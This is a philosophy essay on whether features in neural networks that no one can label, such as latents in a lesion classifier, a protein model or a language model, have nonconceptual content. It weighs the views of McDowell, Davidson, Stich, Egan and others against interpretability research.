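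So Williams requires evidence that a model uses the correspondence with the world. The model's processing must be sensitive to the relations among its internal states, and its success must depend on how well they match relations in the world. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) provide some evidence of sensitivity. They found a vector that, when added to a model's activations, shifts the answer from a country to its capital, from China to Beijing as well as from Poland to Warsaw. The method had no effect in 37% of cases.

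Whether the correspondence explains the model's success depends on the model's task. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone had heard. A model that still answered "Warsaw" would fail at naming the capital but succeed at predicting what people will write. Williams argues that training a model only to predict text gives it the second kind of task, while fine-tuning it on human judgments of honesty and helpfulness can give it the first. A text predictor might still represent real geography as a means to predicting text, but this would need to be shown.

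He suggests testing this by adjusting a model's internal states to match either the real-world structure or the pattern of words more closely, and seeing which change improves its performance more. Chen and colleagues (2023) did part of this. When they moved the internal state for a city away from the one that matched its true location, the model became much worse at naming the country the city is in. However, they tested models trained only on text prediction and measured whether the answers were true, not whether they were likely. They also didn't compare this effect with the effect of changing the match to word patterns.

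This test is harder to apply to a feature that nobody can label, because researchers have to know which real-world structure to adjust the states towards. Chen and colleagues could look up the coordinates of cities, but researchers wouldn't know what to look up for an unlabeled feature in a language model.

Fine-tuning also offers limited help with such features. The people who judge a model's answers don't need a word for the features that produce them, just as the lesion classifier's trainers need no word for T. But they can reward only answers they recognise as good, so fine-tuning would reinforce a feature that tracks something unfamiliar only if the feature also improved answers about familiar things. Coelho Mollo and Millière nevertheless take seriously the possibility that the contents of language models are partly or fully alien, because the models' training and standards of success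 are so unlike ours, though they do not claim to have found an example.

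## The views that deny such features a content about the world

If causes, functions or training fix content, the lesion classifier's feature could represent the texture T even though dermatologists have no term for it. Two lines of argument lead to the opposite conclusion. John McDowell, Donald Davidson and Stephen Stich tie content so closely to concepts that a state matching none of ours seems to have no content, or none we could state. Frances Egan, whose argument doesn't rely on concepts, thinks the scientific account of a mechanism needs no content about the world, so calling a feature a texture detector is a convenience for the people describing it.

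### Reasons and concepts

McDowell's demand for concepts begins with a question about knowledge, namely how seeing something can entitle a person to believe it. His argument in *Mind and World* runs roughly as follows:

1. What a person sees can give her a reason for a belief, and does more than cause the belief.
2. A state gives her a reason only if its content bears rationally on what she believes, for example by implying it, and only if she can in principle scrutinise that content.
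3. Only conceptual contents meet this condition.
4. So the content of what she sees is conceptual.

To see why the second premise is plausible, suppose that a blow to the head makes someone believe that it is raining. The blow explains the belief and may excuse her for holding it, but it doesn't make the belief reasonable. McDowell thinks that a nonconceptual element in experience could likewise explain or excuse a belief but not justify it. He uses Wilfrid Sellars's phrase "the Myth of the Given" for the idea that such a brute impact could justify a belief.

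Heck and Peacocke both reject the third premise. An experience that represents a tile as having a certain shape is accurate only if the tile has that shape. If the experience is accurate, the belief that the tile is square is true, whether or not the perceiver has the concepts to specify everything she sees. A blow to the head has no accuracy conditions, so it can't support a belief in this way. As for scrutiny, Peacocke points out that a person can attend to how the tile looks and ask whether its looking that way is a good reason to think it square. She needs a concept of that way of looking to ask the question, but not to have the experience.

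McDowell and Brewer also claim that an experience can justify a belief only if the two have the same kind of content. One can accept this and still deny that perceivers need concepts for everything they see. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Heck distinguished the view that experiences and beliefs have different kinds of content from the view that they may share one kind but only beliefs require concepts. If the shared content is a set of possible worlds, for example, a person can believe exactly what she sees. Bermúdez objects that the second view doesn't explain why beliefs require concepts when experiences with the same kind of content don't.

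Even if McDowell's argument succeeds, it covers only states that give someone reasons. A feature in the lesion classifier doesn't give the classifier a reason for its verdict, since the classifier can't scrutinise anything. The argument would show that the feature has no content only with the added premise that all content must be able to serve as somebody's reason. McDowell has a different argument against attributing content to states like these features.

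### The frog and its eye

McDowell's "The Content of Perceptual Experience" (1994, reprinted in Noë and Thompson's *Vision and Mind*, 2002) discusses "What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain", a 1959 paper by Jerome Lettvin and colleagues. Scientists say that the frog's visual system informs its motor control system that there is a bug at a certain place. McDowell takes "informs" to be a metaphor. On his view, the eye converts light into events that the visual system can work on, and what happens next depends only on the structure of those events, which mean nothing to the system. He calls the system a syntactic engine and not a semantic one, a phrase he borrows from Daniel Dennett.

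In McDowell's view, the frog itself lives in an environment, copes with it more or less competently, and literally becomes informed that there is something bug-like in front of it. McDowell does not credit frogs with concepts, so he allows that something without concepts can have dealings with content. But he denies that the parts of an animal literally have such dealings.

McDowell would let scientists keep the metaphor, because he thinks nobody knows how to connect the frog's internal mechanism with its competence except by describing the mechanism as if it interpreted signs of the outside world. This "as if" content also has to fit the facts. Someone who watches frogs catching flies might say that the visual system reports bugs, but then discover that it reacts to any small moving speck. They would have to correct the description, even though nothing in the frog literally reports anything.

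McDowell objects when philosophers go on to say that an animal's real dealings with content consist in its access to this as-if content. The internal mechanism enables the frog to be informed about its surroundings, but it doesn't follow that being informed is nothing more than what the mechanism does. If it were, he argues, real content would be as precarious as the metaphor.

A feature is a part of a network, much as the eye is a part of the frog, so on this view its content is at best as-if content. This applies equally to a feature that everyone would label "wheel" and to one that nobody can label. The unlabeled feature lacks only a description that would connect it with what the whole system can do. For many networks, it is unclear whether even the whole system literally deals with content. The lesion classifier receives photographs and returns scores, but it doesn't cope with an environment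 as a frog does, though a language model working as an agent comes closer to doing so.

Cognitive scientists attribute content to parts of people and animals all the time, as Marr did with zero-crossings. The usefulness of this practice doesn't refute McDowell, because he accepts that it may be indispensable. One would have to show that it is useful because the attributions are literally true. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, offers conditions under which they would be. A system has a representation of some property if

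- an internal state carries information about the property,
- the system can exploit that information,
- exploiting it enables the system to behave robustly in ways related to the property, and
- the state plays a causal part in the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

Yetman takes these conditions to be sufficient together but does not claim that each is necessary. None of them mentions a person or a concept. The argument depends mostly on the third condition. Shea's example is a squirrel that gets to a bird feeder in many different circumstances. An explanation in terms of its nerves and muscles would differ from one circumstance to the next, whereas a representation of the feeder's location explains its success in all of them. The fourth condition is meant to keep the account from implying that representations are everywhere. A map of Toronto carries information about the ink available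 at the factory where it was printed, but a person using it to find her way depends only on what it indicates about the streets.

If a state meets these conditions, it is hard to say why its content would be only "as if" content. McDowell could answer that the state still means nothing to the mechanism. That is true, but few people who say that a feature represents edges think that the feature understands edges. The disagreement is then over whether a state can represent something without representing it to anyone. McDowell's metaphor of telling suggests that it can't. But a tree's rings or a fuel gauge can carry information that nobody has received, and the theories that require selection or use as well as information don't require that anyone receive it.

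Yetman's conditions are harder to apply when nobody can label the feature. Researchers test whether a system exploits a state's information by altering the state and checking whether the system's behaviour changes in ways that suit the content they propose for it. Without a proposed content, they can see that the behaviour changes but not whether the change is suitable. Yetman also leaves open whether language models represent the world or only properties of text.

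### A scheme that nobody could translate

In "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974), Davidson argued that we can't make sense of the idea that some speakers might have concepts so different from ours that we could never translate their language. That idea is bolder than the claim that a feature represents T.

Davidson first asks what would make such speakers' noises a language at all. People tend to say that the language organises the world, or fits the evidence, in its own way. Davidson thinks that organising requires more than one thing to organise. Someone can organise a closet by arranging the shirts and shoes in it, but we wouldn't understand an instruction to organise the closet itself and not its contents. So a language that organises the world must distinguish things in roughly the way ours does, and we could then translate some of it.

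To say that sentences fit all the possible evidence, according to Davidson, adds nothing to saying that they are true. The alternative scheme would then be a largely true language that we couldn't translate. But our grasp of what truth in another language amounts to depends on translation. Davidson draws here on the logician Alfred Tarski, whose test for a definition of truth requires it to imply sentences such as this one:

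"Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white.

The part after "if and only if" translates the German sentence. We could not write any sentence of this form for a language we could never translate, so Davidson thinks we don't understand what it would mean for a sentence in that language to be true.

Davidson treats partial failures of translation differently. He argues that we can interpret other people only by assuming that they agree with us about most things, and that we can identify disagreements only against that background. Someone with too many false beliefs about squirrels no longer has beliefs about squirrels, because "too much mistake simply blurs the focus" (quoted in Starzak and Newen, *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*). A strange feature in a language model that otherwise writes intelligible English would be a partial failure. Davidson's argument does not rule out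 such a feature, but it leaves no sharp line between a difference in concepts and a difference in beliefs.

If nobody could ever label a feature, then by his argument we would need evidence that it corresponds to a concept beyond our grasp rather than to no concept at all. The intruder test on the protein latents can't provide that evidence, because its results fit both possibilities.

Thomas Nagel replied to Davidson in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). Someone whose mental development stops at the age of nine will never understand the general theory of relativity, though other people do. Nagel asks us to imagine a species whose members are all like this, in a world without us. A philosopher of that species might argue that every truth must be one that some of them could conceive. He would be wrong, because the theory of relativity would be as true in his world as it is in ours. We can't be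 sure that we aren't in the same position relative to some more capable species.

A follower of Davidson could object that we understand Nagel's example only because we have the concepts the species lacks. This is correct, but the imaginary philosopher's argument still fails, and ours would have the same form. Nagel shows that something can be true even if a species cannot conceive of it.

He does not show that a network's feature has a content beyond our grasp. In the human case, other people know the theory of relativity, and we have plenty of evidence for this besides our ability to translate them, such as their use of the theory to predict how light bends near the Sun. For a network, similar evidence could come from removing an unlabeled latent and finding that the predictions get worse even on unfamiliar kinds of input. This would answer the suspicion that there is nothing there to describe.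 Davidson would still deny that the latent is a concept, since he held that only creatures with a language have concepts.

### What the dog believes

Stich and Davidson each argued that it is a mistake to attribute ordinary beliefs to animals. Suppose a dog chases a squirrel to a tree and barks at it. We naturally say that the dog believes the squirrel is in the tree. But our concept of a squirrel is connected with beliefs that squirrels are animals and hide nuts, and our concept of a tree with beliefs that trees are plants and that their wood burns. The dog has few or none of these beliefs, so describing its belief with the words "squirrel" and "tree" seems to attribute too much to it. Replacing "squirrel" with "small furry animal" doesn't help, because the dog also has few or none of the beliefs connected with our concept of an animal.

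Starzak and Newen reconstruct the argument from this point in two steps. We are justified in attributing beliefs to animals only if we are justified in attributing particular ones, such as the belief that there is a squirrel in the tree. We aren't justified in attributing any particular belief to them, so we aren't justified in attributing beliefs to them at all.

Davidson and Stich support the second step differently. Davidson thinks that a belief is about squirrels only because of its place among endless other beliefs, most of them true. He concludes that a dog has no beliefs, because it doesn't have this endless background. Stich, in "Do Animals Have Beliefs?" (1979), requires that the creature share our background beliefs, whether or not they are true. He allows that a creature might have far fewer beliefs than we do. On Starzak and Newen's reading, the dog may have beliefs, but we can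 never specify them, because every word we could use assumes background beliefs that the dog doesn't share.

Stich's position seems to suit unlabeled features, since a feature could function as a representation even if no sentence of ours specified its content. The same reasoning also casts doubt on the labels of features that labelers find easy. An image classifier's "dog" feature is not connected with any information that dogs bark, have parents or need feeding. If the lack of such connections is why "squirrel" is the wrong word for what the dog sees, then "dog" is the wrong word for the feature. On Stich's view, then, we should expect our words to fit some features less well than others, by degrees, with no sharp boundary between labeled and unlabeled features. They should fit best in language models, which pick up much of our background knowledge from our writing, and worst in something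 like a protein model. Testing this by comparing label scores would be hard, because the latents of random networks also score well.

Starzak and Newen reject both steps of the argument. Against the first, they argue that an animal's patterns of behaviour can justify saying it has belief-like states before we can say what any of them is about. They describe beliefs as informational states that aren't tied to one reaction. If Harry believes that the sun is shining, he may go to the beach if he wants a tan, or stay at home if he worries about skin cancer. Some ants, by contrast, carry dead ants out of the nest whenever they smell oleic acid, so knowing that an ant has registered the smell is enough to predict roughly what it will do. The piping plover is an intermediate case. It distracts predators from its nest by pretending to have a broken wing, and it can learn which people are harmless.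 But learning changes only what sets off the display, so its representation of a predator is still tied to one response.

Researchers could apply the same test to an unlabeled feature by measuring whether it always pushes the output in one direction or whether its effect depends on the other active features and on the question the network is answering. A feature that always raises the melanoma score resembles the ant's response to oleic acid. One that changes a language model's answers about cooking, chemistry and insurance in different ways is closer to Harry's belief. The test can give researchers reason to think that the network uses a feature as information, but it can't show what the information is.

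Against the second step, Starzak and Newen maintain that we can state the contents of some animal beliefs approximately, and that an approximation can be good enough to explain what the animal does. This seems right for the dog. Describing its belief as "There's a squirrel in the tree" lets us predict that it will stay by the tree and lose interest if it sees the squirrel run off. Calling the description worthless because the dog knows nothing about nuts would require an unusually strict standard. For a feature with no label, though, we don't yet have an approximation that could be good enough.

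### Mathematical content and the gloss

Egan's doubts about content would remain even if every feature had an excellent label. In *How to Think about Mental Content* (2013), she asks what computational theories of the mind contain. Marr's theory of early vision, for example, includes a filter whose official description is mathematical. It computes the Laplacian of a Gaussian. Roughly, it blurs the image slightly and then measures how much the brightness at each point differs from the brightness around it.

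This description would still apply if the filter were part of an auditory system or in a world where light behaved differently, because it would compute the same function. Egan's other example is a theory on which the brain plans a reach by subtracting the position of the hand from the position of the target. A sailor who knows where his ship and some buried treasure are relative to his home port could work out his course to the treasure by the same subtraction.

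Egan concludes that there are two kinds of content. A mechanism's mathematical content, which belongs to the theory, consists of the numbers or vectors that its inputs and outputs stand for when we describe it as computing a function. Its cognitive content is what we ordinarily mean by content, such as edges or the positions of hands. It belongs to what she calls the gloss, an informal description that shows how the mathematics accounts for the ability we wanted to explain.

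Noam Chomsky held the more radical view that it is meaningless to ask about the content of a frog's representation of a fly, because the theory has no notion of content. Egan thinks he underrates the gloss, because the theory of vision sets out to explain how we see what is where, and someone has to show that a device computing a certain function helps us do that. But she agrees that the scientific theory itself contains no representations of edges.

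The difference between function and gloss is easiest to see in a feature small enough to compute by hand. Suppose that a unit in the first layer of the lesion classifier receives the brightness of three neighbouring pixels, x₁, x₂ and x₃, each between 0 and 255. Its activation is

a = max(0, 2x₂ − x₁ − x₃ − 20)

| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 2x₂ − x₁ − x₃ | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 50, 50, 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 200, 200, 200 | 0 | 0 |
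| 50, 70, 90 | 0 | 0 |
| 50, 90, 50 | 80 | 60 |
| 50, 90, 90 | 40 | 20 |
| 90, 50, 90 | −80 | 0 |

The unit is active exactly when the middle number exceeds the average of its neighbours by more than 10. Overall brightness and steady gradients don't affect it. The formula gives one answer for each of the 256³ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, so it defines exactly what the unit computes, and we can write it down without having a word for what the unit detects.

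Someone studying the classifier might label this unit "fine pale streak on the skin". That label goes well beyond the formula, which gives no reason to prefer it to other descriptions. If the three numbers were the loudness of three neighbouring pitches, the same unit would respond to a tone that stood out from the sounds around it. If they were the temperatures on three successive days, it would respond to a single warm day. Even for photographs of skin, "streak" is not quite accurate, because the unit also responds weakly to the boundary of a broad pale patch, as the fifth row of the table shows.

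Egan makes a similar point with a story about two planets. A visual mechanism called Visua responds to edges on Earth. On Twin Earth, where light behaves differently, a physically identical mechanism responds to shadows, which helps the creatures there see what is around them. A theorist who wants to sell one textbook on both planets writes that the mechanism represents "edgedows", a property that covers edges and shadows. Readers dislike the new word, and sales on Earth fall. Egan concludes that "edgedow" is as scientifically respectable as "edge", and that we prefer "edge" because it suits the questions people on Earth ask.

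### What the function leaves out

The mathematics alone may not explain why a network succeeds. Suppose that in one clinic 8% of all lesions are melanomas, but 30% of those that activate the streak unit are. A second clinic uses a lamp that leaves thin reflections on moist skin. There the unit fires mostly at reflections, and only 8% of the lesions that activate it are melanomas. The unit computes the same function in both clinics but helps with diagnosis only in the first. Someone who had only the formula could predict every activation but couldn't tell which clinic was which.

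Egan agrees. She counts facts about the normal environment as part of the theory, and in her *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, a summary of her later book, she calls them its "ecological component". They include reliable correlations between things in the world and states of the mechanism, such as that between streaks and the unit's activity in the first clinic. She claims that the function and these facts together explain the success, and that saying the unit represents streaks adds only clarity to the explanation.

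The function also doesn't determine which of a feature's responses are errors. Suppose that the values 50, 90, 50 come from a real streak in one photograph and from light glinting off a hair in another. The activation is correctly computed as 60 both times. By the function alone, only a malfunction counts as an error, as when faulty hardware returns 45. We can call the response to the hair an error only by bringing in the task of examining skin. A technician who used the same unit to find photographs spoiled by glare would count the response to the real streak as the error.

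Egan accepts this consequence too. She holds that a state has accuracy conditions only relative to a gloss. In poor light, for example, we may mistake a shadow for the edge of an object. The visual mechanism still computes its usual function, and we say that it misrepresents the shadow only because doing so has not enabled us to see what is there this time.

Whether this makes error a matter of convenience depends on what determines the task. On Shea's account, the lesion classifier's training determines it, whatever anyone now finds interesting about the network. Egan replies in *Content is pragmatic*, a critical notice of Shea's book, that his account reaches determinate contents only by relying on pragmatic considerations. Her standard example is a frog whose internal state correlates with flies, frog food and small dark moving things. She thinks which of these we treat as the content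 depends on whether we want to explain the frog's place in its habitat, its survival or how its prey-catching mechanism works.

A fixed task may not be enough to determine what a unit represents, as the streak unit shows. Training makes it an error for the network to call a harmless lesion a melanoma. When a glint causes this error, the unit may have misrepresented the glint as a streak, or it may have correctly represented a bright middle pixel, which the later layers wrongly treated as a sign of disease. Both descriptions fit the misdiagnosis. Shea would try to decide between them by asking which correlation best explains the successful diagnoses, but Egan doubts that the answer is independent of what we want explained.

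Some critics think the line between theory and gloss is less sharp than Egan's view requires. A reader of the blog summary objected that a theorist can't choose the relevant correlations without some idea of what the system is doing, and that calling it a "prey-catching mechanism" already interprets it. Egan replied that the ability to be explained is described in terms of success and failure, but that the explanation need not be. This answers part of the objection, but the ecological component still depends on someone's choice of what to explain, and Egan grants that relevance is partly pragmatic.

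Others question the mathematical content itself. *Troubles with mathematical contents* argues that it fails tests that theories of content have to pass, including determinacy. For example, a circuit whose output voltage is high only when both input voltages are high computes "and" if high voltage stands for "true" and "or" if it stands for "false", and the wiring doesn't determine which. Shagrir's *On Egan's Conception of Computation* likewise suggests that computation and content may be more closely linked than Egan allows. The indeterminacy is less pressing for artificial networks, since engineers have settled which electrical states stand for which numbers, but the exactness of the formula then depends on a human convention.

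In *Representationalism Defended*, Matthen accepts mathematical content as an important discovery but denies that cognitive content is merely a gloss. He thinks the relation between the two lets us understand how a perceiver is related to her surroundings. Another reply, *Decoding cognitive neuroscience*, sets out principles for telling which studies use content to explain something and which use it only as a gloss. One might check, for instance, which distinctions later stages of the system can recover from a state. If the lesion classifier's later layers could never use the difference between two textures, it would be wrong to say that an earlier feature represents one of them to those layers, even if researchers found that description convenient.

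Of these views, Egan's makes a missing label seem least troubling. Researchers have the network's parameters, so they can compute exactly what any feature does on any input, although the formula for a feature in a middle layer may have millions of terms. If no description of the world fits, they can describe the pattern in the input instead, as Marr did with zero-crossings when the causes of a state were too varied for one name. They can also invent a word like "edgedow". In her *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan adds that scientists want theories that hold even where a particular gloss does not apply.

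But the ecological component has to describe the world too. To explain why an unlabeled latent helps a protein model predict structures, researchers would have to say which property of proteins the latent correlates with. If the property is merely unnamed, or if people could learn to recognise it, researchers can eventually specify it, perhaps with a long list of distances between atoms. If nobody could ever grasp the property, they could say only that the latent correlates with whatever makes it fire, which explains nothing. They could still calculate every prediction the model makes, but they would not know why the predictions are right.

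## Whose concepts are missing

In the standard examples of nonconceptual content, somebody has the concept that the perceiver lacks. Most people lack the concept of a zero-crossing, but Marr had it, so he could say what their visual systems register. An untrained person looking at a paint chip lacks the concept red27, but the colour scientist describing that person's experience has it. Nobody has the concepts needed to say what the unexplained Boltz-1 latents represent, including the people trying to explain them.

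### Bearers and labelers

The bearer of a state is the creature or system that is in the state. The labeler is whoever tries to say what the state represents. In the philosophical examples, the labeler is the theorist. Each may have or lack the concept needed to specify the content, so there are four combinations.

| | The labeler has the concept | The labeler lacks the concept |
|---|---|---|
| The bearer has the concept | Anna believes that her car is in the driveway, and a neighbour reports her belief. | A physicist thinks about the curvature of spacetime, and a nine-year-old tries to report her thought. |
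| The bearer lacks the concept | An untrained person sees red27, and a colour scientist reports what she sees. | A latent in a protein model represents some property of proteins, and neither the model nor any biologist has a concept of that property. |

Philosophers in Evans's tradition use "nonconceptual content" for cases in the bottom row. Räz uses the term for contents that people have no concept of, so his cases belong in the right-hand column. Only the protein latent counts as nonconceptual in both senses, and that case is hypothetical because nobody has shown that such a latent represents anything.

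If the physicist in the table tells the child that she is thinking about the curvature of spacetime, he can correctly repeat this, though he barely understands the words. A biologist can't ask Boltz-1 to name a feature that puzzles her, but she can ask other people, and a chemist might recognise it at once. The case would then move to the left-hand column without any change in the network. So whether a feature is unmatched depends on who is labeling it, whereas whether the bearer has the concept depends only on the bearer.

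### What the classic arguments still prove

The arguments from colours, zero-crossings and infants have the same form:

1. A state represents something as being C.
2. Its bearer lacks the concept C.
3. So a bearer can represent something as being C without having the concept.

To use this argument, people have to replace C with a concept they have, such as red27 or tree. A labeler with no concept for what a latent responds to can't do this. She can learn from the argument that the latent could have a content even if the network lacks the concept, but not what that content is.

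Without the conceptual constraint, a theorist can describe what someone perceives using concepts the perceiver lacks, but she can still use only the concepts she has herself. For example, Peacocke's proposal for specifying what someone sees uses concepts that the perceiver doesn't need to have. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he takes every point that the perceiver can distinguish and states whether there is a surface there, and if so its orientation, solidity, hue, brightness and saturation. The content consists of all the ways of filling the space around the perceiver that fit this description.

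Stating a content takes concepts even if the content isn't made of them, because stating what one represents is different from representing it. A photograph can show a face without having any concepts, but someone needs concepts to write a caption for it.

McDowell's demonstrative concepts are also less useful to a labeler than to a perceiver. A perceiver can think "that shade" because she sees the shade, but a labeler sees only the proteins that activate the latent. Those proteins have countless properties in common, so "that property" doesn't pick one out. The labeler would at least need to recognise other proteins with the property, much as Kelly's re-identification condition requires. The intruder test measures something close to this ability, and the judge did not show it for most of the Boltz-1 latents.

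The argument from learning is more helpful if we apply it to the labeler. Peacocke thinks people can learn the concept of a pyramid because they can already see things as pyramid-shaped. Similarly, a dermatologist could probably learn a concept of the texture T, because she can already see it, even if she has never paid attention to it. But no human sense responds to a pattern in the distances between thousands of atoms. A biologist would have to build a concept of that pattern from concepts she already has.

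### States and contents

In 2000, Heck distinguished state nonconceptualism from content nonconceptualism. Both views hold that beliefs require concepts and experiences don't. State nonconceptualism allows that beliefs and experiences can still have the same kind of content, while content nonconceptualism holds that their contents differ in kind. So if a colour scientist believes that a chip is red27, a state nonconceptualist can say that she believes exactly what an untrained person sees, but a content nonconceptualist has to deny this.

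Alex Byrne and Jeff Speaks argued that the usual arguments establish only state nonconceptualism. The colour argument shows that someone can see red27 without having the concept of red27, and the argument from infants shows that a baby can see a tree without having the concept of a tree. Both conclusions concern what the perceiver needs to have the experience, not what its content is made of. Heck agreed in 2007 that the standard colour argument has this gap, and developed a version meant to close it. The objection has less force against arguments about the content itself, such as Crane's argument that the content of the waterfall illusion is contradictory.

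Philosophers can also disagree about state nonconceptualism even if all content is of one kind. Someone like Robert Stalnaker, who identifies every content with a set of possible worlds, can still ask which states require concepts.

Bermúdez (2007) objects that state nonconceptualism doesn't explain why only beliefs require concepts. Defenders of the view might answer that beliefs have a different role in a person's thinking, one that depends on her concepts. Bermúdez would then ask why that role depends on concepts, which is nearly the original question. They might say instead that experiences feel a certain way and beliefs don't, but it isn't clear why a state with no feel should require concepts. Bermúdez thinks the natural explanation is that beliefs and experiences have different kinds of content, and that anyone who accepts state nonconceptualism should therefore accept content nonconceptualism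 too.

Josefa Toribio (2008) reaches the same conclusion from a different premise, that a description of what a creature represents must be faithful to how the creature apprehends the world. How it apprehends the world depends on its abilities, so we can't correctly attribute conceptual contents to a creature with no conceptual abilities. An argument that a creature can be in a state without having concepts is therefore also an argument about the state's content.

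Neither reply is decisive. Bermúdez thinks the other explanations are poor and so infers that the contents differ, but someone may find a better explanation. Toribio starts from an idea that Stalnaker's approach rejects. In 2014, Laura Duhau defended the distinction between state and content against arguments of this kind.

The dispute affects what a missing label would mean. If only state nonconceptualism is true, an unmatched feature could represent an ordinary fact about proteins, and a biologist who acquired the right concept could believe exactly what the feature represents. If content nonconceptualism is true, a sentence might never capture exactly what the feature represents, no matter how many concepts she acquired. This would also apply to features that everyone can label, because the word "wheel" would only approximate what a wheel detector represents. Toribio's idea makes the problem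 worse, because a faithful label would have to reflect the network's abilities, and a network that classifies photographs can do very little with wheels. The difference between labeled and unlabeled features would then be partly a matter of how closely words can approximate what they represent.

### Whether a network has concepts of its own

A network that has a concept its labelers lack is more like the physicist than like the untrained person looking at red27. Whether a network can have such a concept depends on how much we require for having a concept.

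On the minimal view, it has one for every feature that reliably separates its inputs, including those nobody can label. (Some philosophers hold a similar view about people. Connolly argued in 2010 that the processing in early vision and similar systems may involve concepts.)

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, set a stricter requirement. They argue that a feature works like a concept when it lets a model connect the many ways in which one thing can appear. Their example is the Golden Gate Bridge feature, which responds to "the coloured bridge in SF", to descriptions in several languages and to pictures of the bridge. Only this bridge produces its strongest activations, though similar bridges may activate it weakly. Amplifying the feature changes what the model writes, which is evidence that the model uses it.

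Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that some features won't match human concepts. A model learns any distinction that helps it predict the next token, whether or not people find that distinction natural. By their standard, a feature that nobody can label could still work as a concept for the model. Its content would then be conceptual in Evans's sense, and the arguments for nonconceptual content wouldn't apply to it. But the evidence they rely on is harder to get for such a feature. Researchers could still amplify it and see whether the output changes, but to show that it responds to one thing in many forms, they would have to know what that thing is.

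The richer view also requires the thinker to appreciate the grounds for applying the concept. A language model can list the marks of a death cap, but this doesn't show that its death cap feature depends on them. Researchers could test this by removing the cup and the white gills from a description and checking whether the feature still fires. Even if it stopped firing, that would show only that the feature is sensitive to those marks, not that the model treats them as reasons. The most demanding view requires the thinker to defend its judgments, which Boltz-1 and the lesion classifier can't do. A language model writes justifications on request, but they count only if they express what produced the judgment.

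The answer may also differ between parts of one network, with one part meeting a given standard for having concepts and another failing it. In *Formats of representation in large language models*, Mallory argues that we shouldn't expect a network to have a single kind of vehicle or format. In a language model, directions in activation space may carry some contents, and distances between activations may carry others. The model can use these distances through attention, the mechanism that lets one token draw on information from earlier ones. Some of these representations are arbitrary, like names, while others have a structure that mirrors what they represent.

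### Recombining words

Evans's generality constraint is easier to test on a network than the demand for justification, because it requires only that representations combine freely. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that nothing in a connectionist network guarantees free combination, and that a network that did guarantee it would only be implementing a classical system of symbols.

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, survey tests of how models handle new combinations of words. A model trained on most of the internet may have seen almost any combination, so researchers train models on small artificial datasets that leave some out. In some tests, the model must use a known word in a new position in a familiar kind of sentence, such as making a word the object when it had always been the subject. Standard transformers, the kind of network behind chatbots, do this almost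 perfectly. Other tests use kinds of sentence that were absent from training, such as ones with a longer chain of prepositional phrases. Yao and Koller found in 2022 that standard transformers failed these almost completely. Wu and colleagues argued in 2024 that the tests were partly to blame. After they removed accidental patterns from the training data without changing its meaning, the models improved considerably.

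Lake and Baroni (2023) trained a transformer on many small artificial languages so that it could work out the rules of a new one from a few examples. It matched human accuracy on new instructions and made similar mistakes. Critics found that it still failed on trivial variations, such as repeating an action more often than in training. Whether this counts against the network depends on whether it is compared with a classical system of symbols, which would apply the rule however long the sequence, or with people, who don't always do so.

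Adding up the directions for properties can't tie those properties to particular objects, so other research looks inside the networks for a way of doing this. Feng and Steinhardt (2023) found that on certain tasks, language models show which attribute belongs to which entity by adding matching vectors, called binding IDs, to the activations for both. This is good evidence that language models can recombine familiar contents. It is of little help in understanding features that nobody can label, because researchers choose the words or attributes to recombine in advance.

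### How adjectives change the latents for a noun

If a network's concepts were individual latents, combining two concepts should leave the latents for both active. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) tests this with phrases such as "yellow shovel". A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the latents that are active on "shovel" should remain active on "yellow shovel".

The researchers wrote 200 sequences, each starting with a noun and adding up to five adjectives, and put every phrase in the sentence "This is a …". They recorded which latents were active on the noun each time and calculated

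lost-latent rate = (latents active on the noun alone but not after the adjectives) / (latents active on the noun alone)

If 50 latents were active on "shovel" alone and 30 of them stayed active in "yellow shovel", the rate would be 20/50, or 40%. The actual rates were typically 20% to 60%. They rose as the researchers added adjectives, and often in later layers. The pattern was broadly similar in models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

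An autoencoder that always keeps the K largest latents has to drop an old one whenever a new one becomes active, so some losses aren't evidence about the network. But the losses also occurred in autoencoders without this limit. Another possible cause is that a more specific latent replaces a general one, as a "yellow tool" latent might replace one for tools. But autoencoders designed to reduce this effect showed much the same trend, so it is unlikely to be the main cause. Interference between directions that aren't quite perpendicular also seemed too weak to explain the losses.

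The researchers applied the same autoencoder to earlier layers and found that, in the middle of the network, roughly 60% of the lost latents had been active before. Of these, around 80% were close to zero on the noun, and few were strongly negative. The network therefore seems to have stopped using them at that point rather than suppressed them.

This doesn't show that the networks violate the generality constraint. Evans describes the thought that x is F as exercising two abilities, the ability to think of x and an understanding of what it is to be F. He doesn't require the same physical item to be active whenever the thinker uses a given ability. A model could represent yellow shovels with different latents from those it uses for shovels in general. The losses do suggest that a single latent is a poor candidate for the model's concept of a shovel, because it may be inactive in many thoughts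 about shovels.

The study also compared latents with human judgments about categories, such as the judgment that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. The researchers ranked the members of each category by how many latents they shared with the category's name, and found almost no correlation with people's rankings of typicality. Sorting the words by shared latents produced groups somewhat like human categories, but no better than sorting by the raw activations did. So even where a network groups things much as we do, its groups may have a different internal structure.

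### Representations a model can put into words

A more direct test of recombination comes from Anthropic. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for internal states that a model is ready to express in words, mostly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model changes its activations layer by layer, and the activations in the final layer determine which token it outputs. The researchers measured how a small change in the activations h at layer ℓ and position t affects the final activations at the same position and later ones, then averaged over positions and a thousand texts:

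J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for t′ ≥ t

Multiplying this by the matrix that turns final activations into token scores gives one direction in layer ℓ for each token in the vocabulary. Pushing the activations along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average, to say "spider" now or later. The averaging is meant to separate what the model could say in many contexts from what it is about to say in a particular context.

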